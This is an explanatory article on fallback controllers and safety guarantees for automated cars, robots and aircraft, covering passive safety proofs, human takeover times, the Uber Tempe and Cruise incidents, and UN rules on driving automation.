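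The model is pessimistic because it fixes the robot's whole path in advance, while a real robot could watch the person and dodge. Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2012), in *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments*, cite a result that a robot can always escape if it is several times faster than everything around it, but they consider such assumptions unrealistic. Althoff, Althoff and colleagues write in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* that the set of inevitable collision states in crowds is often so large that the robot has to stop and wait too much. They instead estimate the probability of a collision and let the robot accept some risk.

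### Where stopping does not settle the matter

**A car boxed in on a motorway.** A car surrounded by other vehicles cannot stop them from hitting it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that any motorway with more than two lanes leads to this position. A car programmed never to enter it could not drive at all.

Suppose all the cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, and the one to the left of the automated car drifts towards it and will hit it in 1.5 seconds. Full braking for that long drops the automated car back by 6.75 metres, enough to clear a car 5 metres long. But another car is 10 metres behind, and its driver also takes 1.5 seconds to react. By then, that car is 3.25 metres away and closing at 9 metres per second. Even if the automated car stops braking, the car behind needs 6.75 metres to match its speed. Braking to avoid the first crash therefore causes a second, so the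 automated car is safe only while its neighbours drive reasonably.

A car that stops in a traffic lane can be hit from behind. A lorry driver travelling at 25 metres per second who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 100 metres to stop. If a bend hides the stopped car until the lorry is 80 metres away, the lorry hits it at 14 metres per second. The risk also grows the longer the car stays there. If one driver in 10,000 would fail to avoid the car and 1,000 an hour come up behind it, the chance of a crash is about 10 per cent in the first hour. A fallback that can reach the hard shoulder, like the layered design that accelerates to merge, is therefore valuable.

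**A stop on a level crossing.** A car can remain stopped on a level crossing, but it is safe there only until the next train arrives. A train at 30 metres per second that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 450 metres to stop. Driving off is a better fallback. From a standstill, a car 5 metres long that accelerates at 3 metres per second squared clears a 10-metre crossing in 3.2 seconds, if its engine works and there is space on the far side. A decision module should therefore confirm that there is space before the car enters, and allow for another vehicle taking it.

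A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight, and it can circle only if it has room. A level turn at 50 metres per second and a bank of 30 degrees has a radius of about 440 metres, so a full circle does not fit in a valley 800 metres wide. A circle is also forward invariant only in a model that leaves out fuel. If the state includes fuel, the aircraft leaves the backup set when the tanks run dry, and the proof fails. The recoverable states are then those from which the aircraft can still reach a runway and land. The same applies to a drone that hovers on a battery.

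Switching off a ventilator is not a safe fallback if the patient cannot breathe unaided. An adult at rest uses about a quarter of a litre of oxygen a minute, and lungs full of ordinary air hold enough for only a minute or two. The fallback has to be an active controller with its own electronics and battery, such as one that delivers breaths at a fixed rate and limited pressure. When that battery runs out, someone has to ventilate the patient by hand with a bag. The artificial pancreas described earlier has a fallback that switches the pump off, but this is safe only for a time, because a patient with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin can become dangerously ill within a day.

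In these states and places, the machine can still act, but the protection lasts only until a train arrives, the fuel runs out or another driver makes a mistake. A proof of permanent safety leaves these events out of its model. Engineers can either include them and accept a time limit on the guarantee, or prove a weaker guarantee that still holds.

### Guarantees that promise less

Passive safety guarantees that the robot will be at rest if a collision occurs. In *Towards Safe Vehicle Navigation in Dynamic Urban Scenarios*, Maček, Vasquez and colleagues designed a planner for an automated car that accepts a movement only if the car could then brake to a stop before hitting anything. The planner checks this only at the end of the plan's first segment, because it makes a new plan before the second begins. The one-step check in Simplex saves computation in the same way.

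The proof resembles that for the car and the wall. Let v be the robot's speed, b its braking and V the highest speed of anyone nearby. Define the spare distance as

gap − v² / (2 × b) − V × v / b

The second term is the robot's stopping distance, and the third is how far a person could walk before the robot stops. While the robot brakes, the sum of these two terms shrinks at a rate of v + V. The gap cannot shrink faster than that, whichever way the person walks, so the spare distance never falls. If it was positive when braking began, the robot stops without a collision. The argument only has to cover the time the robot takes to stop.

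Stefan Mitsch, André Platzer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University have proved a version of this with theorem-proving software, which checks every step. Their model lets the robot accelerate at A for up to ε seconds before it can react, so the required gap is

v² / (2 × b) + V × v / b + (A / b + 1) × (A × ε² / 2 + ε × (v + V))

For a robot that moves at 1.5 metres per second, accelerates and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, and checks ten times a second, the required distance is 4.8 metres if people walk at up to 2 metres per second. Further proofs allow for sensor errors and imperfect actuators. Others show that the robot can still reach waypoints and pass through intersections, so the rules are not so strict that it can never move. The theorems are about models of ground robots, and they apply to a real robot only if it matches its model.

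A robot may not see everyone nearby. Bouraine and colleagues treat each point on the edge of its field of view as a person who might walk in any direction at top speed. They define a braking inevitable collision state as one from which every braking trajectory leads to a collision before the robot stops. Their algorithm keeps the robot out of these states.

The induction works because each new observation can only shrink the area where a person might be. Someone the robot sees now must be inside the disc drawn for them a moment ago, and their new disc stays inside the old one. A braking path that avoided the old discs therefore avoids the new ones, and the robot can always finish it if it finds nothing better. Bouraine and colleagues also note that if everything that moves obeys the rule, there are no collisions, because both parties to a collision would have to be at rest, and two stationary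 things cannot collide.

Passive safety requires robots to move slowly near people. With the same braking and walking speeds, and ignoring reaction time, a robot 1.5 metres from a person can travel at no more than 0.65 metres per second, compared with 1.7 near a fixed obstacle at the same distance. On a street, the required speeds are too low to be practical. If a child could run out from between parked cars at 3 metres per second, starting 1 metre from a car's path, the child would reach the path in a third of a second. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared, with no delay, could stop in that time only if it were travelling at about 8 kilometres per hour or less.

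Automated cars on public roads do not offer this guarantee. In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact. The braking made the impact much less severe.

Passive safety also permits a car to swing in front of a lorry and stop dead, because the car is at rest when the lorry hits it. Passive friendly safety, as Bouguerra and colleagues define it, adds the requirement that others have enough room to avoid the collision if they want to. A robot must then leave a larger gap so that a person has time to react and stop. If the person takes half a second to react and then slows at 2 metres per second squared, the gap grows by 2 metres. For the lorry in the earlier example, it grows by 100 metres.

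Christian Pek, Matthias Althoff and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich define an invariably safe set for road traffic as the states from which a car can avoid collisions indefinitely, given the predicted movements of other road users. Computing this set exactly would be as hard as finding every inevitable collision state, so they compute a smaller set from conditions that are easy to check, such as a safe distance to the vehicle ahead. A fail-safe trajectory is a short emergency path that ends in this set.

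The method works like Black-Box Simplex, with the latest fail-safe trajectory as the stored plan. The car executes a piece of its intended trajectory only after the software has found a fail-safe trajectory that starts where that piece ends. The software predicts every movement that traffic rules allow other road users to make, so the method guarantees that the car will not cause an accident while they obey the law.

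In 2020 they published tests on critical urban scenes recorded in real traffic. The car executed only trajectories that the software had verified, even when its planner ignored all other road users. This is good evidence that the method does not depend on the planner. It is weaker evidence of how traffic would respond to the car, because the recorded road users could not react to it.

| Guarantee | What it promises | What others must do | How far ahead the check looks |
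|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute safety | No collision ever | Move as predicted | Without limit |
| Passive safety | The robot is at rest in any collision | Stay below a top speed | Until the robot stops |
| Passive friendly safety | The robot is at rest and others had room to avoid it | Stay below a top speed, and brake in time if they want to avoid a collision | Until the robot and then the others could stop |
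| Fail-safe trajectories with an invariably safe set | The car does not cause a collision | Obey traffic rules | Until the car reaches the invariably safe set |

### Stopping in practice

An automated car's fallback ends in what is formally called a minimal risk condition. Standard J3016, from the engineering association SAE International, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The car may stop in its lane or first drive out of traffic. "Minimal" is relative to the car's available options, and the car needs information about its situation to choose well among them.

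On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath it, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, after which it was programmed to leave the traffic lane.

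Moving out of the lane is often the better fallback, for the reasons given above about the lorry. Here the car had already stopped, and staying still would have been much safer. The fault was in the car's estimate of its state. A decision module that uses only the car's position and speed would have approved the manoeuvre, because neither shows whether someone is under the car. The following month, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and changed it so that they would stay still after this kind of crash.

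In the second event, cars stopped too readily. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city, and many Waymo robotaxis halted at or in junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that some waited a long time for an answer. Waymo suspended the service and told its cars to pull over.

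One car that waits at a dark junction delays a few drivers, but hundreds waiting at once can block the roads that fire engines need, so a stop that is safe for one car may not be safe for a fleet. The cars also relied on the same group of people to answer their requests. Suppose that these people could handle 120 requests a minute and 300 arrived each minute. After ten minutes, 1,800 cars would be in the queue, and the last would wait another 15 minutes. A test of one car at one dark signal would not reveal either problem. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross such junctions more decisively instead of stopping to send a request.

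## Human drivers and operators as the fallback

Many systems use a person as their fallback controller. When an airliner's autopilot disconnects, the pilots must fly the aircraft, and some cars that drive themselves on motorways ask the driver to take over when they reach the limits of their software. Engineers can prove that full braking will stop a car before it reaches a wall, but they have no comparable proof that a person will take over safely.

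Standard J3016 defines both the minimal risk condition and the levels of driving automation. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and step in whenever necessary. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals them to. At Level 4, the car can reach a minimal risk condition by itself, so it needs no driver within the conditions it is designed for.

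In Simplex terms, the automation is the advanced controller and the driver is the fallback. At Level 2 the driver is also the decision module, because the driver must notice when the automation is about to make a mistake.

### What a person cannot guarantee

The recoverable set of full braking depends on the gap and the speed, which a car can measure. A driver's recoverable set also depends on where the driver is looking, how tired they are and whether they understand what is happening. Software can observe some of this, such as gaze direction, but nobody has a model that uses it to predict which states the driver can recover from.

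A person can also turn a recoverable state into an unrecoverable one. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was in level flight and would have stayed safe if the pilots had held its attitude. Instead, one of them pulled the nose up into a stall, and the crew never recovered from it. All 228 people on board died. The ice that disabled the autopilot also gave the pilots false airspeed readings, so a single fault affected both controllers.

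With a human fallback, unlike in the designs described so far, the safety proof depends on how good the advanced controller is, because people become less ready to take over as the automation improves. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made this argument about industrial plants. An automated plant leaves its operators to watch for faults and take over when one occurs. People lose attention after about half an hour of watching a display on which almost nothing happens, and their skills fade without practice. When they do have to take over, something unusual has usually gone wrong, so they need more skill than before. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs help, may require the greatest investment in training operators.

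Later experiments support parts of this argument. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers fly a simulated aircraft while software monitored the engine gauges. Those whose software was consistently reliable missed many more of its failures than those whose software alternated between good and bad periods. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact after years of automated flying, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

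Better automation can still make the car and driver together safer, but by less than the automation itself improves. Suppose a car needs its driver's help once every 1,000 kilometres and the driver fails to help one time in 100. Together they fail once every 100,000 kilometres. If better software needs help only once every 100,000 kilometres, but the driver now fails one time in five, they fail once every 500,000 kilometres, which is a fivefold improvement from software that is 100 times better.

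### How long drivers take

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers took to intervene after automation asked them to take over, or after an event made a takeover necessary. The average time in a study was typically around 3 seconds. Drivers were slower when they were holding a phone or tablet or doing a visual task, and faster when the situation was urgent or when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment. Times also varied more in studies with longer averages. Weaver and DeLucia (2022) analysed 51 experiments and also found that other activities made takeovers worse, especially activities that use the same senses as driving. They found only weak evidence that shorter warnings made takeovers worse.

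Drivers take longer to resume control when they are not under time pressure. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) put 26 people in a simulator at 70 miles per hour and asked them to resume control when nothing dangerous was happening. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and their times were longer and more varied when they had been reading.

These figures measure when a driver first acts, which can be well before the driver has the car under control. In a simulator study, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise the car's position in its lane after the automation switched off. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) found that drivers with 5 seconds' warning made faster but generally worse decisions than those with 7 seconds.

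Even a driver who is looking at the road with both hands on the wheel may not act. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) asked 106 people to supervise highly reliable driving automation on a test track for about half an hour. The car ahead then changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Among 76 of the drivers, 21 hit the object while looking at it, despite reminders to supervise and instructions about the system's limits. Victor and colleagues attribute this to the drivers' expectation that the car would deal with the object.

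Most of the other evidence comes from simulators, where volunteers know they cannot be hurt and that researchers are watching them. In ordinary use, a driver might be asleep, or might have gone months without a request to take over. Takeover times vary widely in the experiments, but the results are a poor guide to how slow the slowest drivers will be on real roads.

### Planning for the slowest drivers

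At 130 kilometres per hour, a car travels 36 metres every second, so a ten-second takeover covers 361 metres. To be safe, engineers have to base their calculations on a takeover time that nearly every driver can meet.

Suppose the time drivers take to regain control follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 5 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.6. The average is then 6 seconds, but the slowest 1 per cent take more than 20. Suppose also that a stationary obstacle blocks the lane and the car holds its speed until the driver has control. The driver then brakes at 6 metres per second squared and needs 109 metres to stop.

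| Takeover time that engineers plan for | Distance covered before the driver has control | Total distance needed to stop | Drivers who would take longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s (the average) | 217 m | 325 m | 38% |
| 10 s | 361 m | 470 m | 12% |
| 20 s (the slowest 1 per cent) | 729 m | 838 m | 1% |

At this speed, planning for the average driver makes about two-thirds of all gaps up to a kilometre recoverable. Planning for the slowest 1 per cent reduces this to 16 per cent. The human fallback is useless for obstacles the car detects itself, because a 250-metre sensor range would be too short even for the average driver. At 60 kilometres per hour, the slowest 1 per cent would need 360 metres.

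One per cent is a high failure rate for a fallback. If 100,000 cars each issued one takeover request a month, 1,000 drivers a month would respond too late at that rate. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of drivers fail, engineers would have to test about 300 randomly chosen drivers without a single failure, and most takeover experiments are much smaller.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

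On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car running the company's own driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and published its report in 2019.

| Time | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s before impact | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
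| 5.2 to 1.5 s before | Changes her classification several times and never predicts her path correctly | Looking down |
| 1.2 s before | Recognises that a collision is coming and begins a one-second pause | Looks up about 1 s before impact |
| 0.2 s before | Ends the pause, sounds an alert and begins to slow | Has not yet acted |
| 0.02 s before | Operator's steering disengages it | Takes the wheel |
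| 0.7 s after | Already disengaged | Brakes |

The car was travelling at about 43 miles per hour when the software detected the danger, and it hit her at 39. Uber's engineers had added the pause because false alarms would otherwise have made the car brake unnecessarily. They expected the operator to act in a real emergency, but the software gave no alert during the pause. If the brakes had acted instantly, braking at 7 metres per second squared from the start of the pause would have reduced the impact speed to about 15 miles per hour.

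The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and gave her distraction as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one several months earlier.

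Uber's design treated the operator as a fallback that was always available. It had no module to check whether she was ready, and its software alerted her too late for any human to respond. The car already had a simpler machine fallback, Volvo's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system disabled it while Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking active. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

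### When the driver does not respond

Rules for Level 3 cars require a machine fallback in case the human one fails. The main example is *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads with no pedestrians or cyclists and a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original version limited these systems to 60 kilometres per hour, but the limit has been 130 since January 2023.

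The regulation defines a transition demand as "a logical and intuitive procedure" for transferring driving from the system to the human driver. The warning must escalate within 4 seconds, and any film or game on the car's own displays must stop as soon as the demand begins. The system keeps driving meanwhile. If the driver does not take over, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand began. It switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, aiming for a deceleration of no more than 4 metres per second squared. A system approved for more than 60 kilometres per hour must also be able to change lanes during this manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder.

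For an event the car knows about in advance, such as the end of the road section where the system works, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if nobody responds. At 130 kilometres per hour, the car travels 361 metres during the ten seconds and 163 metres while braking, a total of 524 metres. This is a recoverability check in which the fallback is the car's own manoeuvre. The calculation does not include the driver's response time, so it holds even if the driver is asleep.

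When the car detects an unexpected event, such as roadworks, it must immediately signal the driver to take over. The driver may not have time to respond, so the car must, without the driver's help, be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed up to its maximum operating speed, and must brake or swerve if a collision is imminent.

The system also checks that the driver is available. At least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, must have confirmed this within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise the car gives a warning, and if the driver's availability is still unconfirmed after 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand. A driver who loses consciousness just after a successful check might therefore go unnoticed for 30 seconds, then fail to respond to the warning for another 15 and the demand for 10 more. At 130 kilometres per hour, the car would travel almost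 2 kilometres before it began to stop, which is tolerable only because the automation is still driving.

This protection has gaps. If the driver takes hold of the wheel, the system has to confirm that they are attentive, for instance by checking that they are looking mainly at the road ahead. But the drivers in Victor and colleagues' experiment were also looking ahead when they crashed. Once the driver has control, the system switches off, although it may reduce its steering support gradually. The drivers in Merat and colleagues' study drove unsteadily for half a minute after taking over. After a severe failure, such as a loss of power, the car may begin the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately, but the regulation allows for the possibility that the car can no longer meet all the requirements. If the car stops in its own lane, it faces the risk from following traffic described in the previous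 section.

### Cars without a fallback user

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that writes vehicle regulations adopted two texts on automated driving systems. Both also cover cars with nobody on board to take over. One is a global technical regulation for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The other, UN Regulation 185, is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Regulation 185 will take effect unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months, according to a notice the United Nations (2026) sent to governments on 30 July.

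*The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, distinguishes ADSF-1 features, which need a fallback user who must resume control when the system requests it, from ADSF-2 features, which need no fallback user. Before an ADSF-1 feature hands over control, it must verify that the user is ready. If the user is absent or does not respond, the car must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition, which is similar to the minimal risk condition.

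Regulation 157 sets specific times and rates of braking, but the new texts rely mainly on a safety case, the manufacturer's structured argument, with evidence, that the system is free from unreasonable risk. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley's analysis of the January draft, notes that the draft contains requirements such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" but no quantitative performance requirements. This suits a technology with many possible designs, but manufacturers must choose which percentile of drivers to plan for and defend the choice.

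Guidance on this is still developing. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises the working group's papers from spring 2026. One proposal on testing the fallback response removed earlier references to the number of users and to statistical methods for choosing it. Another, on user tests in general, says participants should not be limited to engineers and encourages manufacturers to give a statistical explanation for the number they chose. A third recommends omitting an explanation of one safety-case requirement, because the group has not fully explored how the two kinds of feature would differ in reaching a mitigated risk condition.

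In its comments to the US road safety regulator, Consumer Reports (2026) argues that the draft's benchmark, a "competent and careful human driver", is insufficient without objective criteria for measuring it. It also wants independent assessment of safety cases, so that manufacturers do not decide alone whether their systems are safe enough.

### One remote worker and many cars

Robotaxis have no driver to take over, but their operators employ people who can help remotely. In remote assistance, the worker answers a question or suggests a route, and the car still drives itself. In remote driving, the worker steers, so any delay in the video or commands adds to the stopping distance.

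In 2023, Cruise said that its cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 per cent of the time on average and that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. Suppose there are six assistants for 100 cars, each of which needs help 3 per cent of the time. On average, three cars need help at any moment. If the cars need help independently of one another, more than six need it at the same time only about 3 per cent of the time, and the wait is usually short.

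A single event can make many cars request help at once, as the power cut in San Francisco did. If one assistant is responsible for 17 cars, all 17 request help at the same moment, and each request takes half a minute, the last car waits eight minutes for its turn. Hiring more assistants shortens the wait, but a company that planned for every car to request help at once would need one assistant per car and would save nothing by removing the driver.

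A remote worker can also be wrong. In January 2024, a Waymo car in San Francisco entered a junction on a red light after a remote worker missed the light and told it to proceed. An approaching moped rider lost control and fell.

Engineers can limit both risks by treating the remote worker as part of the advanced controller. The car then checks the worker's suggestions like any other command, and never needs an answer to stay safe. The fallback is to stop or move out of traffic, which the car can do alone. This doesn't stop a fleet from blocking junctions while its cars wait for answers.

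The first versions of the 2026 UN texts do not address remote assistance, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as a future topic for the working group. The group did discuss police instructions, which driverless cars also have to follow. The United Kingdom proposed guidance that would allow a manufacturer to rely on remote intervention or let the officer drive the car. Consumer Reports recommends that incident reports state whether the system requested a takeover, whether it had remote help, and how far the cars drove. Without such records, nobody outside the company can tell how often the human fallback works.

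### The machine as the pilot's fallback

Automatic ground collision avoidance reverses the roles, with the pilot as the advanced controller and the machine as the fallback. The US Air Force began equipping its F-16s with such a system, Auto GCAS, in 2014. The later barrier-function flights on the X-62 used the same arrangement.

The software compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain and continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began recovering now. The recovery is always a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at about 5 g. When the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre itself and then returns control to the pilot.

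An aircraft upside down in a 30-degree dive at 250 metres per second descends 125 metres every second. It would lose 125 metres of height in a one-second roll and roughly another 210 in the pull-up, so the fallback has to start about 340 metres above the ground, less than three seconds before impact. A warning to a pilot who took two seconds to react would have to sound 250 metres higher, and would then sound in many dives that the pilot had planned and could safely finish.

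Earlier warning systems relied on the pilot to respond, but false alarms teach pilots to ignore warnings or switch them off, and an unconscious pilot cannot respond at all. The designers of Auto GCAS gave it three priorities, in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. It therefore waits until an alert pilot would almost certainly have pulled up already, and the pilot can override it. Because avoiding collisions comes last, the system will sometimes allow a crash rather than interfere. In Simplex terms, the designers chose permissiveness over complete coverage, which is reasonable because pilots would otherwise turn the system off.

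By the early 2020s, the Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. Each save depends on a judgement that the pilot would not have recovered alone, which is easy to accept for pilots who had passed out, like the student in the 2016 incident. The count excludes unnecessary recoveries, so it measures the system's benefit but not its rate of false alarms.

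This fallback has most of the properties that a human one lacks. It performs a single manoeuvre, whose path engineers can calculate and test, and it responds in a fraction of a second. It stays ready even if the pilot flies well for years without needing it. But it protects only against hitting the ground, and it depends on an accurate map and position.

### The case for a human fallback

People can handle situations that engineers left out of the model. On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549 hit a flock of geese soon after taking off from New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger judged that the aircraft could not reach a runway and landed it on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived. A fallback whose backup set contained only runways would have had no reachable place to land. The aircraft's flight envelope protection software still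 helped by keeping the aircraft within limits that engineers had analysed in advance, which prevented a stall while he held the nose up.

A driver is also useful when the car can wait safely for a response. With the takeover times assumed earlier, 88 per cent of drivers would respond within ten seconds, so if a fleet issued 1,000 transition demands, about 120 cars would stop on the road instead of 1,000. The guarantee still comes from the car's ability to stop by itself, but drivers make it much less likely that the car will stop on a motorway.

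Regular practice can also slow the loss of skill, which is why airlines send their pilots back to simulators to rehearse failures that most will never meet in flight. Car owners have no equivalent training, so a driver may get no practice with a transition demand before the first real one. Zhang and colleagues found that even one earlier takeover in an experiment made drivers take over faster.
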